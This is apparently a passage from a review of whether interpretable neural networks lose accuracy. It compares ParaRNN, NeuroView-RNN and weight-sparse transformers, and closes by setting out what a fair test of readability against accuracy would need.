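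The accuracies on classification tasks, in per cent, are below. "Para" marks the version made of pairs, and all the image tasks present pictures as long sequences:

| Task | RNN | Para | LSTM | Para | GRU | Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels in scrambled order | 90.31 | 93.93 | 94.20 | 94.10 | 94.44 | 94.67 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 31.80 | 36.37 | 66.35 | 66.40 | 70.61 | 70.06 |
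| Photographs followed by noise | | | 56.71 | 57.07 | 52.90 | 53.40 |
| Worm movements | 43.33 | 43.59 | 42.82 | 43.59 | 42.82 | 43.33 |

The plain RNN gained about four points on two tasks. The scores of the LSTMs and GRUs changed by less than one point on every task, and fell in two cases. The worm data are a weak basis for comparing the designs, because all six networks scored about 43% while two attention-based networks reached 58% and 61%.

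Cai and colleagues also forecast transformer temperatures and weather, averaging three runs. The plain version of ParaRNN had the lower error in 25 of 32 comparisons, tied in two and had the higher error in five. These counts don't reflect the size of the differences. Its largest relative gain cut the squared error from 4.60 to 3.33, while another of its wins was 0.547 against 0.548.

The standard networks had as many hidden units as ParaRNN, but Cai and colleagues suggest that ParaRNN's extra combining layer may have helped it. Their simulation is a fairer test because it keeps that layer and varies only the size of the small networks. They generated the data with a 128-unit RNN and averaged the results over 25 runs. The error fell sharply when the small networks went from one unit to two, then changed little as the size increased up to a single network of 128. On this task, at least, removing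 nearly all the recurrent connections increased the error very little.

ParaRNN would also make ablation easier. In a single layer, silencing one pair leaves every other pair's activations unchanged, so any damage comes from what that pair sends to the output. But Cai and colleagues didn't test this. They infer ParaRNN's readability from its design and didn't measure whether people can explain it better than a standard RNN.

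### A measured trade-off in transformers

Transformers provide the clearest measurement of how much predictive accuracy a network loses when it is made easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

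One group of researchers scored models' readability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other components with their connections) that still reached a target error when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The score is the typical number of connections in these circuits. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

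OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that making the weights sparser at a fixed total size shrank the circuits but worsened the predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. A sparse model can therefore match a dense model's predictions, but Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use. Whether readability reduces accuracy depends on whether one compares models of equal size, equal computation or equal error.

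Small circuits are only a proxy for understanding, so Gao and colleagues also explained three of them by hand, which took about a day each. The best evidence for one explanation is that it correctly predicted when the model would fail. The circuit, which closes nested lists, averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

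They chose these three circuits for their apparent simplicity, but the circuit for tracking a variable's type was still only partly interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead and includes dense models as a control. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. One could train a recurrent matrix under the same sparsity rule, but the loss in predictive accuracy could be quite different, because the same few weights would have to maintain the memory at every step.

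### What a fair comparison needs

A test of whether a readable network predicts as well as a standard one should compare networks that have similar numbers of parameters, or need similar amounts of computation, and that were tuned with equal effort. Each network should be trained several times, because a single pair of runs can differ by luck. On the Rock dataset, the NeuroView LSTM scored 82%, 74% and 80% with 32, 64 and 128 units, which looks more like noise than an effect of size.

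The test set has to be large and hard enough to reveal a loss of accuracy. OliveOil has 30 test items, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of more than five points. Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a rare ability, as it did for the singular unit that Lakretz and colleagues identified. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none, so it is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, such as one point, and run enough tests to rule it out.

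Readability needs a score too, ideally one that another team could reproduce. Here is how the four main studies compare:

| Method | Size and tuning | Repeated runs | Difficulty of tests | Measure of readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Same trained network, but its modules add up to several times its size | One network per design and depth | Ordinary text tasks | None |
| NeuroView-RNN | Same hidden sizes, far larger output layer | One result per size | Mostly small time-series datasets | Removing time steps, without a random control |
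| ParaRNN | Same hidden size, extra combining layer | 3 for forecasts, 10 for worms, 25 in the simulation | Some long and difficult sequences | None |
| Sparse transformers | Similar prediction error, far more computation | Many sizes and levels of sparsity | General prediction of code, plus 20 simple tasks | Size of the smallest circuit |

None of them meets all four conditions. ParaRNN has the best evidence on accuracy among the recurrent networks, and only the sparse transformers have a reproducible readability score. It is therefore still unknown whether a recurrent network can become measurably easier to explain without losing accuracy.

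A reasonable test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could train standard LSTMs and LSTMs made of pairs on the same text, with the same combining layer and ten runs of each. For abilities such as subject–verb agreement, they would then count how many units each network needs to stay within a point of its full accuracy when the other units are held at their averages. A second team, given only the labels of the needed units, could try to predict which sentences the network gets wrong.
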